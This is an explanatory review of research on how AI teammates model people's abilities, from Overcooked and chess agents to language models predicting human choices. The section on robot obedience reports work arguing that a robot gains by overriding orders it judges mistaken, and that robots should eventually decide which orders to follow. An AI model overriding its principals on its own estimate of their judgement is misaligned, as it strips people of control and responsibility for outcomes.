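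The ratings of the demands are more informative. People who chose the robot's speed rated the demands of the first gearbox at 3.09 but those of the fourth at 1.73, not far above the 1.4 reported by people whose robot had a fixed speed. Those who could choose changed the speed only about once on average, and most soon settled on the fastest setting.

This may help explain the conflict with Bailey and colleagues' experiment, where participants had to make a new decision for every 10 seconds of help. Choosing a comfortable pace at the start of a shift takes much less attention than repeatedly checking whether one needs help. An AI can therefore let a person set the pace without demanding much of their attention, if one choice lasts a long time.

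When needs change too quickly for that, the AI can suggest a change and let the person accept it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 Army aviators, using a model of their workload to drive the automation. In some sessions the aviators activated the automation voluntarily, and in others the system forced the change. With voluntary handoffs, the aviators maintained a better understanding of the situation, trusted the system more, and spent less time checking on tasks it had already taken over.

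Vogl and colleagues also varied whether a display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions. This display increased the aviators' workload, and they did best overall with voluntary handoffs and no explanation. The researchers recommend giving explanations only on demand or in particular phases of flight. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used an automated system more accurately when they had more information about it, but that letting them choose how much to see worked no better than a fixed setting.

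People can also make some choices before they get busy. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* describes an assistant that takes on non-critical tasks under explicit "authority contracts". It steps in based on current and near-future traffic, task load and controller readiness. The assistant still relies on an estimate of the controller's readiness, but it acts within limits that the controller can inspect.

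### Sharing turns between stronger and weaker players

When an AI works with several people, its estimate of one of them also affects the others. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, studied this with 282 people who played a cooperative version of Tetris in pairs, with a shared team score. In each of 30 turns, an algorithm gave one player control of seven falling blocks.

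The algorithm had to find out who was better while also giving that player more turns. It chose whoever had the higher value of

average score + 2√(ln T / n),

where T is the total number of turns in the game and n is how many turns the player has had so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is largest for a player who has had few turns, so one bad start doesn't rule them out. Claure and colleagues also reserved some turns to guarantee each player a minimum share of 25, 33 or 50 percent.

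The weaker player in each pair trusted the system significantly more when guaranteed a 33 percent share than a 25 percent share. Trust was also higher at 50 percent than at 25 percent, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). When the guaranteed share was 25 percent, weaker players rated their own share as less fair than stronger players did (3.97 versus 4.82 on a seven-point scale). One player thought giving the better player more turns "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

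The researchers found no significant difference in the team's score when turns were shared more equally, and the median score was higher. They had expected a lower score because the better player would get fewer turns. Weaker players tended to score less per turn when their guaranteed share was smallest. Claure and colleagues suggest that these players may have stopped trying so hard, in which case the algorithm was partly causing the weakness it was measuring.

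Giving the weaker player a fairer share of turns can lower the team's score only slightly. As an invented example, suppose the stronger player scores 0.8 points per turn and the weaker one 0.5. The team averages 0.725 if the weaker player takes a quarter of the turns and 0.70 if they take a third, a loss of about 3 percent. The team would recover that loss if practice or better morale raised the weaker player's score to 0.575.

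### How a low estimate confirms itself

An AI without the uncertainty bonus or a guaranteed share can exclude someone by accident. Suppose two workers are equally good at a job, and each succeeds 70 percent of the time. A robot lets each of them try it once, then always gives it to whoever has the better success rate so far. There is a 42 percent chance that one succeeds and the other fails. The robot then never gives the worker who failed another try, because that worker's success rate stays at zero, while the other's always stays above zero because it includes a success.

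Claure and colleagues' algorithm avoids this, at least in a short game. With 30 turns, the bonus is about 3.7 after a worker's first turn and 2.6 after the second. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a worker who failed gets another try as soon as the other has had two. In pilot games, the algorithm divided the turns in much the same way whether it guaranteed each worker 25 percent of them or nothing. Over a longer period, though, an algorithm with no guarantee would hardly ever choose someone who kept doing worse, so the researchers added one.

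Someone who gets less work also gets less practice, so a wrong estimate of their speed can become true. Suppose two workers both have Ana's learning curve from the earlier example. Each has done the task once and should take about 126 seconds next time. One was slightly slower by chance, so the scheduler gives the next nine tasks to the other, who should then take about 90 seconds. The slower worker should still take 126. The scheduler's own choices have created a 36-second difference that it can now predict correctly, so checking its predictions would not reveal the problem.

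Giving people the choice can break this loop, since a worker who wants to improve can ask for the job. But someone who believes they are slow may keep handing the difficult parts to the robot, and in a group, a confident worker may take most of the interesting jobs. Guaranteeing each worker a share of these jobs protects people who wouldn't ask for them, though anyone should be able to turn down work that is painful or unsafe.

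### When an assistant overrides a person

An AI can also use a low estimate of someone's judgement as a reason to disobey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that shares a person's goals but has to infer them from the person's orders. The person sometimes gives the wrong order, with errors that follow Boltzmann rationality.

Suppose the robot's experience suggests a 90 percent chance that a box belongs in the attic, but the person tells it to put the box in the cellar. Either mistake would be equally bad. If the robot believes that the person gives the right order with probability r, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the cellar is right at

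0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9(1 − r)).

The probability that the box belongs in the cellar is above one half only if r, the rate at which the person is right, is above 90 percent. A robot that estimates r at 95 percent calculates a 68 percent chance that the cellar is correct, and obeys. One that estimates r at 80 percent calculates only a 31 percent chance and takes the box to the attic. If the person is actually right 95 percent of the time, the second robot overrides them when they are probably right.

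Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, overriding some orders can't lower its expected performance and will raise it if the person makes mistakes. In their model, the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, although it also takes longer to learn what the person wants. For example, a self-driving car can reasonably ignore a child who switches it to manual by accident.

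The guarantee depends on the model being correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed. The person may want the box in the cellar because a baby is asleep next to the attic stairs, but a robot that cannot represent noise will treat the request as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much safer, because the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

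A robot can also avoid relying on its estimate of the person's reliability, β, by learning from orders alone. It can infer only the product of β and the rewards from orders, as from other choices, so a wrong β scales all its estimated rewards by the same factor. This doesn't change their ranking or the robot's actions. A wrong β does matter when the robot combines the orders with prior beliefs, as in the box example, because β then determines how much weight the orders get.

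Milli and colleagues also suggest that the robot obey at first while it tests its model. A robot that learns only from orders should nearly always agree with the first one it receives, since some set of preferences will usually make that order the best choice. If it often can't find any such preferences, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this rule improved the results of simulated robots with incomplete models and did no lasting harm to those with adequate ones.

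These simulations assume that a person's errors are random, so the robot would learn a consistent mistake as a preference. A robot may also confuse physical ability with judgement. If it treats slow or clumsy movements, such as those caused by a tremor, as bad choices, it will estimate a low β for someone whose orders are sensible and may override those orders.

Also, all that counts in the model is whether the box ends up in the right place, so obeying the person has no value in itself. But the person may resent a robot that overrules them, or may have to answer for the result. Miller's first requirement for delegation is that the supervisor keeps responsibility and the authority that goes with it. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience as long as their models are unreliable.

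### Legal limits in the European Union

In the EU, employers who use AI to divide work according to estimates of individuals will have legal duties. The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A scheduler that learns each worker's speed and assigns jobs accordingly seems to fit this description, but a conveyor belt whose speed the worker sets with a dial probably doesn't.

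The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, but not if they profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated predictions of someone's performance at work, and many partner models produce such predictions.

High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must design them so that people can oversee them and disregard or override their output, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using one. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

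The Act already bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that detects when a driver is tired. It would normally be illegal to use a camera to infer from a packer's face whether they are ashamed of being slow.

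## Whether modelling the individual improves the team

The risks and legal duties that come with estimating each teammate's speed and ability are worth accepting only if the team does better than it would with an AI that treats everyone alike.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes augmentation, where a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, from synergy, where they do better than either alone. It cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which AI improved people's results on average but the combination did no better than the stronger of the two alone. Neither comparison shows whether the AI's model of its partner helped. To find out, researchers have to give the same partner two different AIs, one that allows for the partner's limits and one that doesn't.

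### Strong players with weak partners

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in chess. The strong player was Leela, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. The weak player was Maia, a program trained on millions of human games to predict the move a person of a given rating would make. The paper mostly used a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, around the bottom fifth of players on the website that supplied the games.

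They used two games in which a strong and a weak player share one side of the board:

- In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it. The partners can't consult each other.
- In hand and brain, the strong player (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player (the hand) chooses a move with it.

Both teams had Maia as the weak player, and one team always had Leela as the strong one. The other team had one of three agents designed to allow for Maia:

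- The tree agent looks ahead by assuming that everyone plays like Maia. It doesn't use a strong engine at all.
- The expector has a model of each of the other players. In the tag-team game, it considers all four possible results of the next two coin tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it names the piece with the best average over the moves Maia might make.
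- The attuned agent starts as a copy of Leela and trains further on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The expector's choice can differ from Leela's. Suppose the best move is a knight move that gives the team an 80 percent chance of winning. Maia would find it only 30 percent of the time, and would otherwise make a knight move that gives a 40 percent chance. Every likely rook move gives 60 percent. Leela would choose "knight", which gives an average chance of only 52 percent with this partner, while the expector would choose "rook". This is the same gamble as in the earlier game with rewards of 8, 1 and 5.

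Hamade and colleagues measured results by win share, which counts a draw as half a win. All three agents beat Leela's team in both games. The expector did best in the tag-team game, with 66.5 percent, and the tree agent in hand and brain, with 60 percent. But in ordinary chess against Leela, the expector scored only 14 percent and the tree agent 0.5 percent. In Elo, the scale used for chess ratings, the expector was about 315 points weaker than Leela in ordinary chess but about 120 points stronger in the tag-team game, where each had a weak partner. A team with Maia in both roles lost to Leela's team, so being weak wasn't an advantage in itself.

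In the tag-team games, the expector played slightly worse than Leela but left positions in which its partner, Maia, made smaller mistakes. The expector's average move lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner's average move lowered that chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

Some of this advantage came from the opposing team's mistakes. The expector's moves made things easier for its own partner, but they also set traps for the opponents' weak player. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choices led its own partner to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen unaided, and the agent seems to have won by provoking more serious mistakes from the other side. A household robot has no opponents to trap, so these win shares probably overstate what the same methods would gain in a purely cooperative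 job.

### How accurate the partner model has to be

The expector had an exact model of how its first partner chose moves, which no AI has for a person. Hamade and colleagues therefore tested it with 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate one real player rated between 1400 and 1900. The expector used the general Maia model with the nearest rating. Its median win share was 53.3 percent, and it was significantly ahead of Leela's team with 18 of the 23 partners. Its lead over 50 percent was only about a fifth of its lead with the first partner, though the new partners were also stronger and may have needed less help.

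The agents could also misjudge how strong their partner was. Those designed for a 1900-rated partner also did well with the 1100-rated one, but the reverse wasn't always true. Hamade and colleagues suggest that agents designed for the weaker player took more risks to exploit mistakes, and that these risks backfired when the stronger player didn't make those mistakes.

Training with a partner of the right strength wasn't enough either. Agents trained with Maia lost to Leela's team when the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened version of another engine, Stockfish, which was about as strong but played very differently. An AI that knows only that someone is a beginner may therefore prepare for the wrong mistakes.

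All these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with people to future work. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later experiment. In it, 21 club players, rated from 400 to 2200, played hand and brain with a 1500-rated Maia and chose on every turn which role to take. The players usually kept their role, and their moves tended to be worse after a switch. But every player had the same AI partner, so the experiment can't show whether a partner-aware engine would have helped them more than a stronger one.

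Another chess program, Allie, could supply a better model of a human partner. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it to predict both people's moves and how long they think. It matched the strength of players rated from 1000 to 2600 to within 49 Elo points on average. However, they tested it as an opponent rather than a teammate.

### Identifying a partner's strategy during play

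The chess agents were told who their partner was, but an AI that meets a stranger has to work this out while it plays. TALENTS, a method that Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, developed for a harder version of Overcooked, combines this with training on a varied pool. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the full account:

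1. The researchers record games between many artificial players.
2. A neural network learns to compress each stretch of play into a short list of numbers, from which it can predict the player's next few actions.
3. A clustering program groups similar lists together. Each group represents a strategy, such as concentrating on washing dishes.
4. The agent trains with partners generated from these groups. It is told which strategy its partner is using and learns a suitable response to each.
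5. With a new partner, the agent compares what each strategy predicts with what the partner does, and responds to the strategy that has predicted best.

People change strategy during a game, so the agent mustn't become too certain of a partner's strategy. Suppose it is choosing between "cook" and "server", and each action is four times as likely under the strategy the partner is following as under the other. After ten cooking actions, the odds are about a million to one in favour of "cook". If the partner then starts serving, an agent using ordinary updating needs to see 11 serving actions before it rates "server" as more likely.

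TALENTS avoids this with a rule called fixed share. After each update, it takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the strategies. If α is 2 percent in this example, the weight of "server" never falls much below 1 percent and becomes the largest after only three actions.

When the researchers replaced an artificial partner halfway through a game, the version with fixed share scored higher in the second half than one without it. Fixed share also has a mathematical guarantee about how well the agent predicts its partner, but this doesn't ensure a good score. Similarly, more accurate capability estimates didn't always improve coordination in Tisnikar and colleagues' tests.

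The researchers compared TALENTS with two agents that don't identify their partner's strategy. One was a best response to the training pool. The other, GAMMA, trained with generated partners as TALENTS did, but didn't sort them into groups. The table gives each method's average score with new artificial partners when all three started from a pool of players with different preferences.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response |
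|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In the Ring kitchen, the best response did almost as well as TALENTS. When both started from a Fictitious Co-Play pool instead, the best response scored only 289, while TALENTS scored 596. A better pool therefore provided most of the benefit of identifying the partner there, although the better pool also had more in common with the test partners. In Open and Hallway, TALENTS stayed well ahead with either pool.

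TALENTS did worse than the best response in Forced Coordination. The researchers think this is because many of its generated partners were too weak or uncooperative to complete dishes, so the agent rarely earned a reward and learned the job poorly. Training with weak partners can therefore make an agent less competent if it rarely succeeds with them.

The researchers then recruited 119 people online. Each played a four-minute round with each of the three agents, which the researchers had slowed to roughly human speed. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the best-response agent, but the researchers report no such difference between TALENTS and GAMMA. They excluded inactive players and careless survey answers, which left about 86 people in the analysis of scores and 64 in the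 analysis of ratings, judging from the reported statistics.

This is good evidence that an agent that identifies its partner's strategy can outperform a single robust policy when working with real people, but weaker evidence that the identification caused the improvement, because TALENTS and GAMMA also trained with different mixtures of partners. Like the types in Team Space Fortress, a strategy doesn't separate what someone can do from what they prefer.

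### Skill estimates that emerge from training

An agent with a robust policy can also learn to estimate individuals' abilities. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained across many kitchens came to represent its partners' skill without being told to. The researchers used a simple classifier to guess, from the activity inside the agent's neural network, whether a partner was an early, middle or late copy. The classifier did better than chance and improved as the game went on. It didn't work on a similar agent that had trained in many kitchens but only with copies of itself, and without the prediction task, so experience of different kitchens was not enough on its own.

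The agent also adjusted sensibly to how well trained its partner was, though nobody had programmed it to. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, it usually puts the onion in the nearer pot, presumably because it can expect the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the other pot and completes that soup itself.

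Of the people who played with the agent, those the classifier placed in the most skilled group reported the most experience with Overcooked, though skill group and reported experience matched only loosely. The classifier estimates only broad skill, not particular abilities.

The agent also predicted people's movements more accurately in games with higher scores. Skilled players may be easier to predict, or accurate predictions may have led to higher scores. If skilled players are easier to predict, an implicit model will be least accurate for the people who most need the agent to adapt to them.

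In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) encourage this kind of adaptation more directly. They warn that an agent rewarded for learning varied behaviours may just learn different ways of moving about, whatever its partner does. Their method instead rewards the agent for behaviours that stay consistent with similar partners and are easy to tell apart. In Overcooked, agents trained this way outperformed those trained with ordinary pools, including when the partners were human proxies.

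### People adapt too

A person also learns about the AI, so a team can improve even if the AI never changes. In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese found that the 60 people they studied actively adapted to their AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. This adaptation can reduce the benefit of modelling individuals. In the Team Space Fortress experiments by Li and colleagues, people who played with a fixed partner eventually caught up with those whose partner adapted to them.

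Teammates can also get in each other's way when both adapt. Two people who meet in a corridor may both step left, then both step right, each correcting for the other's last move. An agent trained only with partners who never adapt has had no practice at resolving this.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents such practice. In its version of Overcooked, a team can prepare any of three salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each player, and the players can't discuss which to make. The researchers start with simple agents that always make the same salad. They train a second group to adapt to these, then freeze that group and train the final agent with it. They don't let two adaptive agents learn together because such pairs develop habits that don't work with others. Agents trained together succeeded every time with each other but only 19 percent of the time with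 unfamiliar partners.

The second group learned to wait and see what their partner would make. The final agent, having trained with partners who waited, learned to go first. It committed to a salad before its partner in about 80 percent of games, and the partner usually followed.

When some partners could make only certain salads, the agent learned to test them by picking up one ingredient and holding it. Partners who could use that ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. If the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to another salad 61 percent of the time. Overall, it succeeded in 77 percent of games with such partners, compared with 28 to 41 percent for agents with ordinary training. However, it had an advantage because the test partners had learned the same way as its training partners.

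Twenty-five people then played ten games with this agent and ten with PACE, an agent that tries to identify its partner. They delivered a salad in 79.6 percent of games with the nested agent and 52.0 percent with PACE. They also felt less rushed with the nested agent and rated it as more adaptive. Their success rate rose over each round of five games with the nested agent but stayed flat with PACE.

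Biswas and colleagues attribute this rise to the agent adapting to the person. But in simulation the agent mostly chose a salad early and let its partner follow. If it did the same with people, they may have improved because they quickly learned what to expect from it. An AI can therefore help a team by being easy to adapt to, even if people describe the AI as adaptive.

### Prediction, robustness and ease of learning

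A team with a new AI might score higher because the AI predicts the person better, because its policy works with a wider range of people, or because the person finds the AI easier to learn. Most experiments with people compare complete agents that differ in more than one of these ways.

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, come closest to separating prediction from robustness. In their cooking game, the agent sees only the area around it, so its partner is often out of sight. They changed the training partners and the agent's ability to predict its partner independently, which gave these average scores with new artificial partners in one kitchen:

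| | Original generated partners | More distinct generated partners |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't predict its partner | 163 | 182 |
| Agent predicts its partner's location and actions | 183 | 249 |

Each change alone added about 20 points, which could be due to chance given the margins of error, but together they added 86. Prediction was apparently much more useful to an agent that had practised with clearly different partners, so the improvement can't be meaningfully divided between the two changes.

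When the researchers also blocked the predictions from reaching the part of the trained agent that chose its actions, its score fell, especially with partners who spent the most time out of sight. In a study with 66 people, the full agent outscored two alternatives and most often ranked first, but the participants didn't play with the partial versions.

Biswas and colleagues' experiments suggest that training partners can matter a great deal, whether or not an agent explicitly models its partner. Their nested training raised the success rate with adaptive partners from 53 to 87 percent for an agent with no partner model. The rate rose from 50 to 70 percent for an agent that had explicitly learned to predict its partner's observations and actions, and from 35 to 92 percent for a variant of that agent. Each design was tested with different partners, so success rates can be compared fairly only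 within a design.

An AI that predicts its teammates well, or plays well with many kinds of teammates, may still be hard for people to learn to work with. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people play Hanabi with an AI trained to cooperate with strangers and with a simple program that followed fixed rules. The scores were no better with the trained AI, and people disliked it because they found it unpredictable. Fixed rules can be an advantage when the person has to adapt to the AI.

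Researchers could separate the AI's learning from the person's by splitting up experienced teams. Suppose a team's score rises from 60 to 80 over ten games. The researchers then make a copy of the AI, erase everything it has learned about its partner, and have the same person play with it. They also pair the original AI with a newcomer. If the experienced person scores 76 with the reset copy, most of the improvement came from the person's learning. If the score drops to 62, the AI's knowledge of that person mattered much more. The newcomer's score shows how much of that knowledge is specific to the original partner.

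Sycara, Hughes and colleagues (2020) used a similar idea to study adaptation in *Adaptation in Human-Autonomy Teamwork*. By comparing participants' performance with different partners, they separated each person's contribution from the pairing's and found that both affected the team's score.

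## What language-model assistants assume about people's abilities

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. Nobody gives it a list of its user's abilities, so its partner model is implicit, and researchers have to infer its assumptions from its predictions. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model may overestimate how rationally people think because editors remove mistakes and faulty reasoning from much of the writing it learns from.

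### Predicting which gamble people choose

Liu and colleagues tested this with choices between two gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 and a 50 percent chance of $10. A gamble's expected value is its average payout, so both of these are worth $5. If the chance of winning $10 were 55 percent, that gamble would be worth $5.50. Someone who always maximised expected value would take it, but many people would still prefer the guaranteed $5.

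The researchers used 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked five models from 2024 to predict what a participant would choose, and the models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The researchers compared these predictions with people's actual choices and with the choice that had the higher expected value. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

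| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| People themselves | | 0.48 |

When the models reasoned step by step, their predictions of people's choices followed expected value almost exactly, although the actual choices followed it only loosely. When the models answered immediately, their predictions were erratic rather than too rational, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When GPT-4o was asked what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and came closer to what people had done.

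Step-by-step reasoning also led a model to give the same answer each time the researchers repeated the question, so it in effect predicted that everyone would choose alike. If 60 percent of people choose a gamble, such a prediction identifies the majority choice but overstates its share by 40 percentage points. This may be why GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160 even though its correlation with people's choices improved slightly.

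Expected value is a demanding standard, however, because someone who reasons well may still take the certain $5 to avoid risk. The experiment shows that the models predicted people's choices badly, but it can't show how much of the error came from overestimating people's ability to reason.

People also tend to assume that others are rational. In a second experiment, models saw what someone had chosen from several sets of sweets or electric shocks, and judged what the choice revealed about the person's preferences. With sweets, GPT-4o's judgements correlated 0.97 with those of human participants, and both were close to the predictions of a version of Boltzmann rationality. A prediction that assumes too much rationality may therefore seem plausible to the person reading it. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles, so it is unclear whether a human assistant would have predicted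 them any better.

### Newer models

Later models have made a similar mistake in a guessing game. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which each player picks a number and tries to come closest to a set fraction of the average. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 100 and the fraction is two-thirds. A player who expects the others to choose at random, for an average of 50, picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and continuing this reasoning leads to 0. But if the others average 33, the target is 22, and a player who chose 0 will probably lose.

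HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models often lost by playing "too smart", whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of participants in business experiments. On average, the models' decisions were closer to optimal than people's, but not always. In a forecasting task, all the models reacted less to new figures than people did. This made them more accurate than people when conditions were stable and the best response was to ignore the latest change. When conditions were shifting, people reacted slightly too little, and the models were even further from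 the best response.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed too. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models maximised expected gains unless their instructions gave them a different task. Both studies tested what the models themselves would choose. A model could choose rationally and still correctly predict that its user won't, so these results are only indirect evidence of how models represent their users.

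### Judging what people find hard

An assistant that teaches someone algebra needs to know which problems they will struggle with. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models could estimate the difficulty of about 4,200 questions from a US medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT, a US college admission test. The models saw each question with its correct answer, and results from real test-takers showed how hard each question was.

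On average, the models' estimates had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulties. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models did worst on the medical exam, with an average of 0.13. They may have trouble judging which of its questions are hard for people, since more than 90 percent of the models could answer 70 percent of the questions that people found hardest.

Advanced models also underestimated difficulty overall. A tutor that ranked topics correctly but underestimated their difficulty would teach them in a sensible order and move on from each too soon.

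The researchers then asked the models to answer as weak students would. GPT-5's accuracy on SAT maths fell only from 92.4 to 91.4 percent, and on SAT reading and writing it rose from 97.6 to 97.8 percent. Difficulty estimates did improve when the researchers averaged those made with no particular student in mind and those made for weak, average and strong students. Averaging raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think this happened because averaging cancelled out noise, not because the model had imitated any of these students well.

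A teacher might remember what they once found difficult, but a model's own mistakes are a poor guide to what people find difficult. In pairs of questions where GPT-5 got one right and one wrong, it rated the one it got wrong as harder only 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a beginner. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage".

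### Making a model read like a child

Newer models have the same problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on a reading test. The pupils answered 69 percent of questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 97 percent, even though it was told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly". Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5 percent.

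Balog and Bakken then limited what the model could remember. In one version, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model has to answer every question from those facts. In another, the model sees each question first and picks at most two facts that seem relevant.

The table shows how far each simulated group's average score was from the pupils', and how closely the questions that were hard for the group matched those that were hard for the pupils. It also includes a second group of real pupils for comparison.

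| | Gap in average score | Correlation on question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, instructions only | 28.7 points | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, four facts per text | 12.9 points | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4, two facts per question | 27.1 points | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, instructions only | 28.5 points | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four facts per text | 3.1 points | 0.30 |
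| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, two facts per question | 23.8 points | 0.45 |

With four facts per text, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got about as many questions right as the pupils did, but it mostly got different ones wrong. Random guessing matched the pupils better than the model did on which questions were hard, presumably because questions with several boxes to tick were hard for the pupils and are also hard to guess. A simulated pupil like this might help a school predict its average score, but it wouldn't help a tutor decide which passage to explain again.

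Models have similar trouble imitating weak writers. In *SWIM* (2026), models working only from instructions wrote essays with a median of 304 words, compared with 167 for real students. To imitate the weakest students, Claude mostly added spelling and capitalisation errors to very simple sentences. Further training made the sentence structure more realistic, but the simulated weak writers still made 84 percent fewer grammatical errors than real ones, while simulated strong writers made only 5 percent fewer.

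These experiments measure what people get right or wrong, and none tests whether a model can predict how long a person will take. The chess program Allie learned to predict thinking times from recorded games, but a general assistant would have to estimate how long its user needs to read a contract or find a setting on their phone, often without any record of how long that person took on earlier tasks.

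### When the user has to act

An assistant often can't finish a job alone and has to talk its user through part of it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with technical support for mobile phones. In earlier tests, the user only supplied information and the assistant did everything else. Here they share control. The assistant can look up the customer's account and switch on roaming, but only the user can read the phone's status bar, turn off airplane mode or restart the phone.

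Another language model plays the user and operates a simulated phone. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works, so the assistant gets no credit for a correct instruction that the user never carries out.

The researchers also ran the test without a user, giving the assistant control of the phone as well. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a user, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the tasks with a user, so it must have solved about 52 percent alone. These models are from early 2025, and current ones would probably solve far more, so the difference between the two conditions is more useful than the success rates themselves. That difference doesn't come only from having to guide a user, because the assistant also received a written summary of the problem when it worked alone.

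The "easy" simulated user was a 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills. The "hard" one was a 64-year-old retired librarian who got flustered and didn't know terms such as "VPN". Assistants tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. When the simulated user had no description, assistants did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes worse. The researchers assigned each task to only one kind of user, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

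Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't explicitly model the gap between experts and novices. A high score therefore doesn't show that an assistant has adjusted its explanations to the user. To test that, researchers could have the same assistant help real beginners and real experts fix the same phone problem. A good assistant would explain what a VPN is to those who need it and skip the explanation for the rest, and both groups would get their phones working.

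### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated user is a human proxy, like the programs that stood in for people in Overcooked. It can mislead designers in the same way, because an assistant that does well with it may have learned to work with language models rather than people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers dealing with the same assistant. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and customer ratings into a similarity score from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of real people compared with each other scored 92.7.

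The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom seemed unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly tried another approach, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and found that it raised the assistant's success rate above the rate it achieved with people. Simulated customers also gave better reviews, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18 percent of the scale.

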